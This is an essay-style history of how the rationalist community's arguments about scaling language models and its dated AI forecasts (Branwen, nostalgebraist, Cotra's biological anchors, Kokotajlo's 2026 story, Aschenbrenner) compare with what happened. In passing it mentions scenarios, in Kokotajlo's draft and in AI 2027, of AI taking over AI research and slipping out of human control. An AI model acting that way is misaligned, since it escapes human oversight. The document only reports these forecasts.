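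A language model's early gains in prediction are large and require no understanding, while its later gains are tiny. Branwen imagined a sentence in which Janelle eats some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that always gets the pronoun right beats one that picks "he" or "she" at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering that a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead improves prediction even less. But by that stage the model has already made the easy gains, and the remaining ones depend on understanding cause and effect, other people's intentions or a chain of logic. He concluded that a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand what it was reading.

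Branwen had known this argument for years and never found it convincing. It felt "too much like a magic trick". The argument is about what a near-perfect predictor would need, and it leaves open whether any real network could become one. Such a network might need more text than exists, or an impossibly large computer. Or it might use all its capacity to learn more facts and never learn to reason.

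GPT-3's few-shot results moved Branwen. In a few-shot test, the user puts some worked examples into the prompt, such as French sentences with their English translations, and adds a new case for the model to complete, without adjusting the model's parameters. Tested this way, GPT-3 could translate, unscramble anagrams, do simple sums and solve word analogies from American college-entrance tests. Branwen called this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and thought GPT-2 had been too small for it.

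His explanation was that a big network contains a huge number of small competing models. For addition, a model that memorises sums does well early in training, because storing a few thousand answers takes little capacity. But the internet contains too many sums to memorise, so eventually learning to add takes less capacity than storing the answers. He thought the same pressure would then favour more general procedures for working out what a text requires. He offered this as a guess about a question that researchers were still debating, and it is still a guess.

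Branwen also made a numerical case. GPT-3's error was about what OpenAI's scaling laws had predicted. He calculated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's error, from 3.3 to 1.73, and that a thousand times more compute would reduce it to about 1.24. The first comparison mixes units, because he calculated GPT-2's error with base-2 logarithms, whereas OpenAI's formula for GPT-3 uses natural ones. In matching units, GPT-2's error was about 2.3, so GPT-3 had cut it by a quarter. The mistake made his case look weaker than it was. If a fall of a quarter had produced all of GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2, the next fall, of 28%, would be a step of about the same size, or perhaps slightly larger.

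He thought the next step was affordable. GPT-3 had used perhaps $5 million of computing, an outlandish sum for a machine-learning project but trivial compared with the cost of a particle accelerator. He therefore expected models 100 to 1,000 times larger, and said that trillions of parameters looked possible and useful. He guessed that models would solve several standard language tests by the time they reached ten trillion parameters.

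Branwen argued that OpenAI's rivals had the money to build a model like GPT-3 but lacked the conviction. In his view, Google Brain wanted things it could soon put into products, and DeepMind expected to reach AGI by building the equivalent of a brain part by part, with a new invention for each part. Academics mostly preferred research that a graduate student could afford. He thought OpenAI could not beat DeepMind using DeepMind's approach, so it had less to lose by betting that size was enough. On 26 October 2020, five months after GPT-3, he noted that no other comparable model had passed even the 17 billion parameters of one that Microsoft had announced before GPT-3.

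Branwen was right about the method but underestimated how willing rival organisations would be to adopt it. He thought it unlikely that many would change their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". DeepMind announced a language model of 280 billion parameters in December 2021, and a race was plainly under way by 2023. In the same essay he asked, intending it to sound far-fetched, whether people would soon be discussing vastly bigger models trained on video and text, with reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks. He added the answer "Roughly, yes" in October 2025.

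Branwen admitted he had been surprised. He had expected OpenAI's next model to have about 100 billion parameters, and other companies' results had led him to think that the returns to size were already starting to diminish. When he became interested in AI in 2004, he had dismissed believers in scale as numerologists, but he now wrote, "I was wrong and they were right." The believers he named were Moravec, Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei. Only Legg and Amodei had much to do with the rationalists, and it is doubtful whether Amodei was a member of the community. Branwen also wrote that he knew of no one who had predicted, quantitatively, that these abilities would appear where they did.

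### Finnveden's extrapolation

In December 2020, Lukas Finnveden tried to estimate when language models would pass particular tests, which cannot be read directly from a falling prediction error. His LessWrong post "Extrapolating GPT-N performance" used the scores that OpenAI had published for GPT-3 on dozens of benchmarks. OpenAI had trained the model in eight sizes, starting at 125 million parameters, and reported scores for each. Finnveden rescaled every score so that 0% meant guessing and 100% meant a perfect result, then plotted the scores against prediction error. Because the scaling laws say roughly how much compute is needed to reach a given error, he could extend the trend to models that nobody had built and estimate what they would cost.

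Results on Winogrande, a test of common sense, illustrate Finnveden's extrapolation. Each question is a sentence with a gap and two candidates to fill it, so guessing scores 50%. With examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 70.0% and the full version scored 77.7%, which become 40% and 55% when rescaled so that guessing scores 0%. The full model gained those 15 points with about 13.5 times as much compute. At the same rate, the remaining 45 points would take three more such increases, or roughly 2,000 times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden used the same reasoning but fitted all the model sizes at once, which is better than drawing a line through two.

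Across the benchmarks, he found that GPT-3 had followed the trend set by its smaller versions. Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least a thousand times more compute, at a cost of around $1 billion in 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that models would reach them with 100,000 to a million times more compute. He thought better software and cheaper hardware could reduce the cost of that larger increase to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years.

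GPT-4 provided a test of Finnveden's estimates in 2023. OpenAI reported a Winogrande score of 87.5%, or 75% after rescaling. It did not disclose the compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3. The simple line above gives about 80% for that amount, which is close for such a crude method. Scores on other tests rose much faster. On a set of hard school-science questions, GPT-3 had scored 51.5% and GPT-4 scored 96.3%, well before Finnveden's thousandfold increase. His estimates were too cautious, largely because they held the training recipe fixed and OpenAI improved it.

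### The dissenter who had read the most samples

The best criticism also came from inside the community. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who worked on language processing, had been a GPT-2 enthusiast from the start and ran a Tumblr bot on it. In "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", written within days of the release, nostalgebraist (2020) complained that OpenAI had made GPT-2 bigger and called it a new generation. He wrote that GPT-2 had shown people the power of large transformers, but that by 2020 everyone knew this, and Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had all built transformers larger than GPT-2.

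He was most sceptical about few-shot learning. On SuperGLUE, a collection of difficult language tests, GPT-3 did better with one example in the prompt, but adding more made little difference. That did not look to him like learning from the prompt. For arithmetic, OpenAI had put 50 solved sums in the prompt, and he asked what GPT-3 could learn from the fiftieth that it had not learned from the first 49. He argued that it would need hardly any examples if it could already add, and that if it was working out the meaning of the plus sign from scratch, it had a general reasoning ability that OpenAI should have emphasised. He doubted that it had such an ability, and suspected that OpenAI's researchers did not know what they were testing.

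He also thought OpenAI had given too little attention to its most interesting result. Its researchers gave GPT-3 made-up words, such as "farduddle" for jumping up and down very fast, and asked it to use each in a sentence. It succeeded all six times. Small children do this easily, but earlier systems had done it poorly. OpenAI still did not test a larger sample.

The comments show that LessWrong was divided. Branwen compared nostalgebraist to the proverbially unreasonable third reviewer of a scientific paper. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the most popular reply, said that OpenAI had predicted with GPT-2 that scale would bring more general abilities, and had now confirmed it. Another user, dxu, pointed out that scores on several tests had barely improved across the smaller models and then jumped with the largest. nostalgebraist looked at the same graphs again and saw noise. He named tests on which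 he thought progress had largely flattened out, including WiC, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Someone in the thread then reported that a user had closed half of GPT-3's gap on WiC just by writing a better prompt.

In *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post*, dated 10 June 2020, Alexander described Branwen and nostalgebraist as smart people whom he broadly trusted on AI. He did not try to settle the argument, and mostly set out the questions that they and others had raised.

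nostalgebraist wrote a longer and better case in July 2021 and published it unfinished that November, as *larger language models may disappoint you*. He set out the enthusiasts' argument in four steps:

1. More compute and data will keep reducing prediction error.
2. This could continue until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in human writing would have most human abilities.
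4. Each affordable increase in size makes models noticeably smarter.

He accepted the first three and rejected the fourth, because the abilities worth having might come only with the last small reduction in error, a hundred orders of magnitude away.

Enthusiasts replied that GPT-3 was visibly smarter than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist spent most of his essay asking how they knew. A plausible continuation of a text may contain mistakes, so a bad answer can mean that the model misidentified the task. A bigger model that does better may only be better at identifying the task. Another community writer, janus, had found evidence of this in translation, where GPT-3's failed responses to prompts without examples were often not attempts at translation at all. nostalgebraist wanted researchers to train models a little on each test, so that correct answers were directly rewarded. He noted that on most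 of OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 with examples in the prompt had done about as well as BERT-Large, a Google model some 500 times smaller, did after such training. Either GPT-3 was much more capable than anyone had shown, or its greater size had improved it very little.

He explained the effect of scale through the training penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gives to the right word. Raising that probability from 1% to 2% reduces the penalty as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. He argued that training therefore rewards a model for fixing its worst weaknesses, so it becomes passable at everything before it is excellent at anything, and each increase in size makes the same abilities a little more reliable. After reading tens of thousands of samples, he felt that bigger models stayed convincing for longer but then failed just as badly. In a GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film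 that he quoted, Bellatrix kills Dumbledore, who later appears alive in the hospital wing. He predicted that GPT-4 would do this "a little less often".

janus answered that small gains in reliability can produce sudden gains in ability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about three times in 100,000. At 99% it finishes more than a third of the time, and at 99.9% about nine times in ten. nostalgebraist replied that he had not thought of this. He had already added a correction to the essay, because early results from a large new set of tests showed some abilities switching on quite suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

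### How the objections look in late 2026

He forecast that future language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with words but stay weak at abstract reasoning, and "little will come of it". The forecast was wrong, since language models now do software work that takes skilled people days and have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The tests on which he saw progress flattening in 2020 are now far too easy to be useful for comparing today's leading models.

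He also wrongly assumed that nobody would want to prompt a language model with a description of a task, since training it on examples of the task worked better. In a later review of his 2020 post, he admitted that OpenAI had "really meant it" and that its decision to sell access to GPT-3 had blindsided him. Nearly everyone now uses these systems by describing the task. In his defense, this works so well because companies first give the models a great deal of further training.

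Current models can keep a long plot consistent, and they rarely bring Dumbledore back from the dead by mistake. They still sometimes fail in ways that no competent person would, and he was right to expect such odd errors to continue after the prose improved.

His explanation of what GPT-3 lacked has held up much better than his forecast. In the exchange with janus he described his own thinking as a game between a babbler, which produces plausible sentences, and a critic, which throws most of them away. GPT-3 had only the babbler, and it could not take back a bad step once it had written one. From 2024 OpenAI and others used reinforcement learning to train models that write out long chains of reasoning, notice errors and start again. Much of the models' recent progress in mathematics depends on this training. That progress is the strongest evidence against his forecast, but it does not show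 that pretraining alone would have been enough, which was the claim he disputed. Still, his forecast was about what language models would become, and he badly underestimated them.

### The academics and the octopus

Many academic critics went further than nostalgebraist and doubted that this kind of training could lead to understanding at all. In The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus granted that GPT-2 worked remarkably well in many ways and wrote stunningly fluent sentences. He also called building a system that could digest internet-scale data a feat in itself. But he objected that GPT-2 still lacked a dependable grasp of what its sentences were about.

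The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the most carefully argued objection in their 2020 paper "Climbing towards NLU". They defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate. A language model is trained only on form, so they argued that it cannot learn meaning from any amount of text.

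They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes so good at predicting the replies that one day it cuts the cable and answers in one islander's place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander reports inventing a coconut catapult and asks for comments, it can offer only vague praise. When a bear attacks her and she begs for advice on defending herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

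LessWrong had already discussed a reply to Bender and Koller's argument. *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?* distinguished between understanding that comes from experience and an "abstract understanding" that comes only from reading. Someone who never fought in Vietnam, for example, can learn a lot about the war from books. Bender and Koller had a good answer to such examples, which is that the reader has seen mud and felt fear and can connect the words to them, while the octopus in their thought experiment has no such experience to start from.

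The argument was vulnerable in its predictions about how language models would behave. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear message and got useless replies. It also could not reliably complete "three plus five equals", and they argued that such sums would be beyond any pure language model. GPT-3 was a pure language model, and with examples in the prompt it added two-digit numbers almost perfectly. OpenAI published that result before Bender and Koller presented their paper at that summer's main conference on computational linguistics. The octopus can learn a good deal about bears from enough messages, because what people write about bears depends on what bears do. In 2019, Alexander had made a similar point about the Civil War.

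Test scores cannot refute the paper's definition of meaning, because they cannot show that a machine intends anything. Someone who thinks meaning requires intention can still say the octopus is only manipulating symbols. But anyone who used the paper to predict what language models would be able to do would have been misled almost at once.

Bender and Koller's view was well within the mainstream. Mind Matters (2020), reporting doubts about GPT-3 that July, noted that their paper had won an award from the Association for Computational Linguistics. Many people outside universities were also unimpressed. When a LessWrong post suggested that companies could already afford far more powerful AI but had not realised it, a reader on Slashdot (2020) replied that there was no evidence such AI was even possible. Academic opinion varied, however. Geoffrey Hinton joked that extrapolating GPT-3's progress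 gave 4.398 trillion parameters as the answer to life, the universe and everything. In December 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, gave the GPT-3 paper a best-paper award.

### Early recognition, after the fact

Branwen thought academics were almost totally indifferent to scale, while nostalgebraist thought everyone in language processing already knew that bigger transformers were better. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft kept building larger models, which supports nostalgebraist's view, at least about benchmark scores. Far fewer people thought that scaling up transformers might lead to general intelligence. Alexander did in 2019 and Branwen in 2020, before most academics and nearly all journalists.

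They were not ahead of OpenAI. The GPT-2 paper had already plotted ability against size, and OpenAI published the scaling laws in January 2020, four months before Branwen's commentary. Sutskever and Amodei were spending millions of dollars on scaling while Branwen, by his own account, still suspected that it was reaching its limits. Opinion on LessWrong was also divided. Its editors singled out nostalgebraist's 2021 essay for recommendation, and one of them called it perhaps the best thing they had read about GPT-3.

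Several of the community's writers worked out why a flawed system that many experts were dismissing might keep improving, and they said so publicly two to four years before ChatGPT showed they were right. The community deserves credit for this, which was uncommon, but not for the larger achievement of predicting the method before language models worked.

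## Dated forecasts of AI progress and how they scored

From 2020, people in and around the community published forecasts with dates and numbers. Many can now be checked, and several did well. How much credit the community deserves depends partly on who scored the forecasts and how many others have been forgotten.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the most influential of these forecasts, put the arrival of transformative AI at about 2050. She posted it on LessWrong on 18 September and asked readers not to spread it too widely, because it did not yet represent the view of her employer, Open Philanthropy. By "transformative" she meant a model that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, and when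 a developer could afford it.

Nobody knew the first number, so Cotra made six estimates of it, called biological anchors, using the human brain as a guide. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) lists her central figure for each estimate, in arithmetic operations, and the weight she gave that estimate.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
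| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of up to about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, tasks of up to about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, tasks of up to about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

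The horizon is the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it has helped. The result is immediate for a model that predicts words, but it might take months for one learning to run a company, so testing each change takes far more compute when the horizon is long. Cotra gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six estimates were much too low.

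Cotra then projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of compute would halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the biggest economy's GDP. Together these projections gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median date to 2050.

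It is too early to score that date, but Scott Alexander checked the growth rates behind it in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex. He used John Crox's comparison, which drew on Epoch AI's data. Cotra had in effect expected the compute available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

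By a rough calculation, the difference in growth rates moves the forecast by about ten years. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, and the medium-horizon anchor was about 11.5 powers of ten higher. At 3.6-fold growth a year, the industry would reach it in about 21 years, and at 10.7-fold in about 11, around 2031. Cotra's own date was later than the slower rate implies, because she expected spending to slow down and gave weight to harder anchors. When Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, it gave 2030.

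Cotra was fairly close on spending and on the price of compute, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Her big mistake was about algorithms, which she expected to improve by roughly 30% a year but which improved threefold a year. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. That rate, an improvement of 68% a year, was already much too slow, and she lowered it further because she thought researchers would find a transformative model harder to optimise than a simple test. She warned readers that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. nostalgebraist, the sceptic about GPT-3, had noticed the same weakness in passing while arguing that the elaborate model depended on one or two guesses.

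Alexander concluded that the method was good and that the forecast failed because of one number. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, blames the method. Multiplying five rough guesses works well if each is off by about a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel and the answer is usually within a factor of five. It fails if one of the guesses has no connection to reality. The reply's example is the evolution anchor, in which over 90% of the computation takes place in nematode worms. Alexander had answered that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The reply compares this to defending an economist whose forecast included the Second Coming and an alien landing on the grounds that they balanced.

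The critic seems right that the anchors added little, if one of them gives nearly the same answer as all six. But because Cotra published her assumptions separately, Crox could find the bad one and replace it.

Yudkowsky had attacked the report in 2021 and expected AI sooner. That now looks like the better judgement, but he gave very few numerical forecasts that can be scored. In *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 review of the dispute, Alexander could cite only an even-odds bet on 2030 that Yudkowsky had made, not entirely seriously, with the economist Bryan Caplan. Yudkowsky also expected some new method to make the report's calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks none has, but the critic counts models that reason at length before answering as such a method. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040.

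### Kokotajlo's story of the years to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had defended GPT-3 against nostalgebraist, published a less formal forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group close to EA. He wrote the most plausible history of 2022 he could think of, assumed it was true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He expected events to depart from the story quickly. He added that anyone who wanted to hold this against him should first produce an equally detailed and more accurate story of their own from 2021.

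Clara Collier, an editor at the magazine Asterisk, interviewed him about the results in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). She called his predictions "frighteningly accurate", though the interview also covers plenty of failures.

| Year in the story | Forecast | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies tune large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | ChatGPT came out that November | Right |
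| 2023 | The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and earn it back within about a year | Costs passed $100 million; OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion | Mostly right |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | The controls came in 2022 | Right, but two years late |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Most were behind schedule, and the shortage got worse | Wrong |
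| 2024 | Excitement about AI fades | It mostly kept growing | Wrong |
| 2024 to 2026 | AI propaganda and censorship transform politics | Little sign of it, though the effect is hard to measure | Probably wrong |
| 2025 | Developers care less about size and more about letting models work longer before answering | Reasoning models and agents became the main area of progress | Right |
| 2025 | Training on the board game Diplomacy produces the first good agents | Developers trained agents on mathematics, code and web research | Wrong about the route |
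| 2025 | Researchers set traps for AIs, get confusing results and argue about them | They did, often | Right |
| 2025 | A popular LessWrong post turns out to be mostly AI-written | Neither Kokotajlo nor Collier could recall one | Probably wrong |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally do serious paid work | They do | Right |
| 2026 | Assistants keep people company by playing video games with them | This was too expensive to be worth selling | Wrong |
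| 2026 | The internet splits into four ideological territories | It has not | Wrong |

Kokotajlo did best on the technology. He predicted that models that predict text would lead to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves, then to agents, and he got the year of each step roughly right. He says he reasoned from what already existed to the obvious next step, and was somewhat lucky with the dates. His forecasts about politics and society were much worse. He assumed that technology companies would keep taking sides in political arguments and would use AI to do it, but they largely stopped taking sides.

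*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) counts 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, of which 19 were fully right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. Predictions for later years were less accurate, with seven of nine fully right for 2022 but only seven of 16 for 2024. The reviewer also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any trend), and every clear failure was rated at least 3.

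The reviewer spent about an hour on this, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who would soon publish a forecast with Kokotajlo. Other people could easily have scored some items differently. For example, Kokotajlo had predicted that the models of 2024 would not be substantially bigger than those of the year before. The reviewer lists this among Kokotajlo's most impressive successes, but when Collier told him that some bigger models had appeared, he agreed.

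Alexander was more generous still. In *Introducing AI 2027*, he wrote of the 2021 story that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then largely retracted the claim by listing errors about the chip controls, Diplomacy and propaganda. He had a stake in Kokotajlo's record because he was presenting a new forecast that he had helped Kokotajlo write.

Kokotajlo also underestimated algorithmic progress, though by less than Cotra. He started from her figures but expected progress to be about 50% faster, so in his story a giant model needs a tenth as much compute in 2025 as it would have in 2020. At the threefold annual rate in Alexander's retrospective, it would need about 1/240 as much.

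The story ends before 2027. Kokotajlo has since explained that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for that year. The years he published are therefore less controversial, and he recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the story sounded about right. He was unusual in writing it down, but he may have been reporting what well-informed insiders already expected.

*AI 2027*, which he and his colleagues published in April 2025, does cover the bold part, with AI taking over AI research and then slipping out of human control. Its timeline has been too fast so far. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), his own team at the AI Futures Project calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By mid-2026, they had moved their expected dates slightly earlier again (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

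### Branwen, Aschenbrenner and the forecasts for 2025

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written on the second anniversary of GPT-3, Gwern Branwen (2022) made forecasts for the next two years. He has since added his own verdicts and a link to an outside evaluation dated 4 October 2024. He says his most important mistake was expecting the big technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let ordinary people use their models directly. ChatGPT came out about six months after the forecast, and its success panicked them into doing so. He doesn't feel bad about the mistake, because nobody at OpenAI saw this coming either.

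Other forecasts he made turned out well. He expected AI to generate music and video, and expected large gains from having models reason in steps and then train on their own best answers. He also suggested that computer theorem-proving might be close to a sudden improvement. Some forecasts were too vague to score, or concerned research that companies later dropped. He predicted no major progress in self-driving cars and has not scored that forecast, although by the summer of 2024 anyone in San Francisco could hail a driverless taxi from Waymo. People who score their own forecasts can make such omissions by accident.

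Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had also worked for an EA grant fund, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that companies would spend extraordinary sums to reach it. He projected that investment in AI infrastructure would be $520 billion in 2026, a number many readers found wild. Dylan Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, reports that the real figure is on track to reach $650 to $700 billion, which would make Aschenbrenner's projection too low by a fifth or more.

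Matthews writes that most of Aschenbrenner's predictions turned out right. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) is more cautious. As of June, it rated three of his eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The three on track concern the growth of abilities, the pace of scaling and investment. AGI by 2027 is among the open ones. "On track" is a weaker verdict than "right", since a forecast that is on track after two years can still turn out wrong. The scorecard's author discloses running a website that tracks these grades.

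At the end of 2024, Cotra and Peter Wildeford, another forecaster from EA, each made forecasts for 2025. Matthews judged them very accurate, and said their main error was to expect AI companies to earn much less than they did. Most of the errors above were also underestimates. In Cotra's case, Matthews was praising someone whose best-known report his employer, the renamed Open Philanthropy, had commissioned. One-year forecasts are also much easier than five-year ones, particularly when trends are steady.

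### What researchers and superforecasters expected

These results would mean less if everyone had expected the same. In 2023, on their blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper collected evidence of what other people had expected. The best evidence comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, by then a professor of machine learning, ran in mid-2021 with the forecasting company Hypermind. The entrants were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They predicted the best scores that AI models would reach on two tests by June 2022.

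MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The best score at the time was 44%. The superforecasters expected it to rise to 57%, and it rose to 68%. MATH consists of problems from high-school competitions, on which models had scored about 7%. The superforecasters expected 13% and thought anything over 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%.

Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters, though he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. He was one of the three EA members who complained to Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy in 2013, so his miss counts partly against the community's wider circle. He learned from it, and his forecasts for July 2023 were good. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th.

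No well-known rationalist is on record with a better forecast for the same tests. In 2021, one reader who answered Kokotajlo's call for rival stories predicted that models would score about 40% on MATH in 2024, but they passed that level in 2022. The same reader correctly predicted that models would pass the American bar exam in 2023.

Surveys of AI researchers show a similar pattern. Katja Grace, a longtime member of the rationalist community who founded the forecasting group AI Impacts, asked researchers in 2016 and 2022 when AI would reach various milestones. Their answers were the forecasts of the field at large, not of the community. The 2016 forecasts were reasonably good overall, though they overestimated progress in robotics and game playing and underestimated it in language. In the second survey, a few months before ChatGPT's release, respondents expected it to take years for AI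 to write a high-school history essay or answer simple factual questions better than an expert. According to Cotra and Piper, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a tournament in 2022 with superforecasters and specialists in AI and other risks. Many of the specialists had ties to EA. In their final forecasts, both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 to $180 million. Companies were already spending over $100 million in 2023, as Kokotajlo had expected. The specialists had first given much higher estimates but lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters. Steinhardt thought the specialists predicted MATH and MMLU scores reasonably well, while the superforecasters' predictions were again too low.

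In early 2022, two members of the community bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, though both had thought it unlikely.

The sceptics who kept forecasting after ChatGPT did badly. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu checked the most widely cited of these sceptics, the writer Ed Zitron. Zitron said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company" and that the big technology firms were turning to AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue was $165 billion in 2024, $201 billion in 2025, and $117 billion in the first half of 2026. Luu has also studied the records of famous futurists, including the enthusiast Ray Kurzweil.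 Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu checked the same predictions and put the figure at 7%.

### The community's own misses

Cotra's dates were too late, Kokotajlo underestimated algorithmic progress, and almost everyone underestimated revenue. Forecasts on LessWrong that language models would stall also underestimated progress. Nostalgebraist's was the best argued of these, but others came later. In March 2025 the forum's editors recommended a long post arguing that no known way of improving these models would lead to AGI. Its author expected further training to make them reliable at particular tasks, especially those with easily checked answers, but useless at others. He thought AGI was fairly unlikely before 2030. Several commenters gave this general picture a 60% to 80% chance of being right.

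The date is still more than three years off, and the author had allowed for progress in mathematics and programming, where answers are easiest to check. But he dismissed much of the apparent improvement as better personality and presentation, which looks wrong given what language models have since done in mathematics.

The community's forecasts about China were also poor. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, an angry LessWrong post from 2025, collects examples. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company and campaigns for limits on the technology, had said there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Another user had written that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete over AGI. In his 2022 forecasts, Branwen called China "overrated, probably". Then in the winter of 2024 to 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released models nearly as good as the best American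 ones and let anyone download them.

Leahy, one of those accused, replied that he had been describing conditions two years earlier, when only American companies were racing, and that things had since got worse. Others pointed out that China still lacked chips and that DeepSeek had caught up with the leaders without overtaking them. These are fair answers to a claim that China would win, but the original claim was that China hardly mattered. Leahy's statement may have described 2023 fairly, but it was a bad guide to 2025, and people were using such statements to argue that a Western pause would be safe.

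Aschenbrenner made a related mistake, though he started from the opposite view. He took China very seriously as a rival but expected freely downloadable models to fall behind. *How did Leopold do?*, an evaluation on the EA Forum, marks this as plainly wrong, the only one of his predictions to get that verdict. In a comment under the post, its author put the best Chinese downloadable models only three to six months behind the leading models. Other commenters contested the verdict, but it still stands in the evaluation.

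### Choosing winners afterwards

Nearly all these forecasts are famous because they turned out well or because the forecasters were already prominent. If 200 people each made ten predictions, each with an even chance of coming true, about 11 of them (5.5%) would get at least eight right by luck. Readers who saw only those 11 records would think the whole group was gifted.

Kokotajlo's story is less open to this objection than most, because LessWrong's editors recommended it to readers in 2021, before anyone knew how accurate it would be. It was also much more specific than a list of coin-toss guesses. But its predictions depended on one another. If large language models kept improving and people paid for them, the chatbots, revenue, new companies and assistants were all likely to follow, so 19 correct predictions are much weaker evidence than 19 independent ones would be.

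The choice of opponents has the same problem. Comparing Kokotajlo with Zitron sets one of the community's best forecasters against a sceptic whom Luu picked for his fame and found to be wrong about nearly everything. A hostile writer could just as easily compare Leahy's statements about China with those of an academic who had followed Chinese research for years.

A fair sample would choose forecasts by a rule that ignores how they turned out. Someone could collect every LessWrong post from 2020 to 2022 that gave a date or a probability for AI and got more than a set number of votes, then do the same for academic papers, company statements and newspaper columns. The people scoring the forecasts should not know who made them. They would also need to record how confident each forecaster was, since giving a 30% chance to something that then doesn't happen is not a mistake.

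Putting the same questions to everyone in advance is better still. Cotra's published list for 2026, described in *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026), would suit this. In each of five areas, including video games and mathematics, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. If her probabilities are well judged, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and about one of the five harder ones. Researchers, superforecasters and sceptics could have answered the same ten questions.

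The 2022 tournament is the closest thing to such a test that included rationalists and their allies. The specialists' first forecasts of training costs were more accurate than their revised ones.

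## DeepMind's early investors, 2010 to 2014

In 2010 the investor Peter Thiel was providing a large part of the funding for Yudkowsky's institute. That year he became the first major investor in DeepMind, after Yudkowsky introduced him to its founders. People who accuse the rationalists of starting the AI race often begin their case with this introduction.

### Thiel and the Singularity Institute

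Thiel had made his fortune at PayPal and from an early investment in Facebook. He started funding the Singularity Institute in 2005, and a year later he and the institute joined Ray Kurzweil in creating the Singularity Summit at Stanford. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer* quotes this history from *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman.

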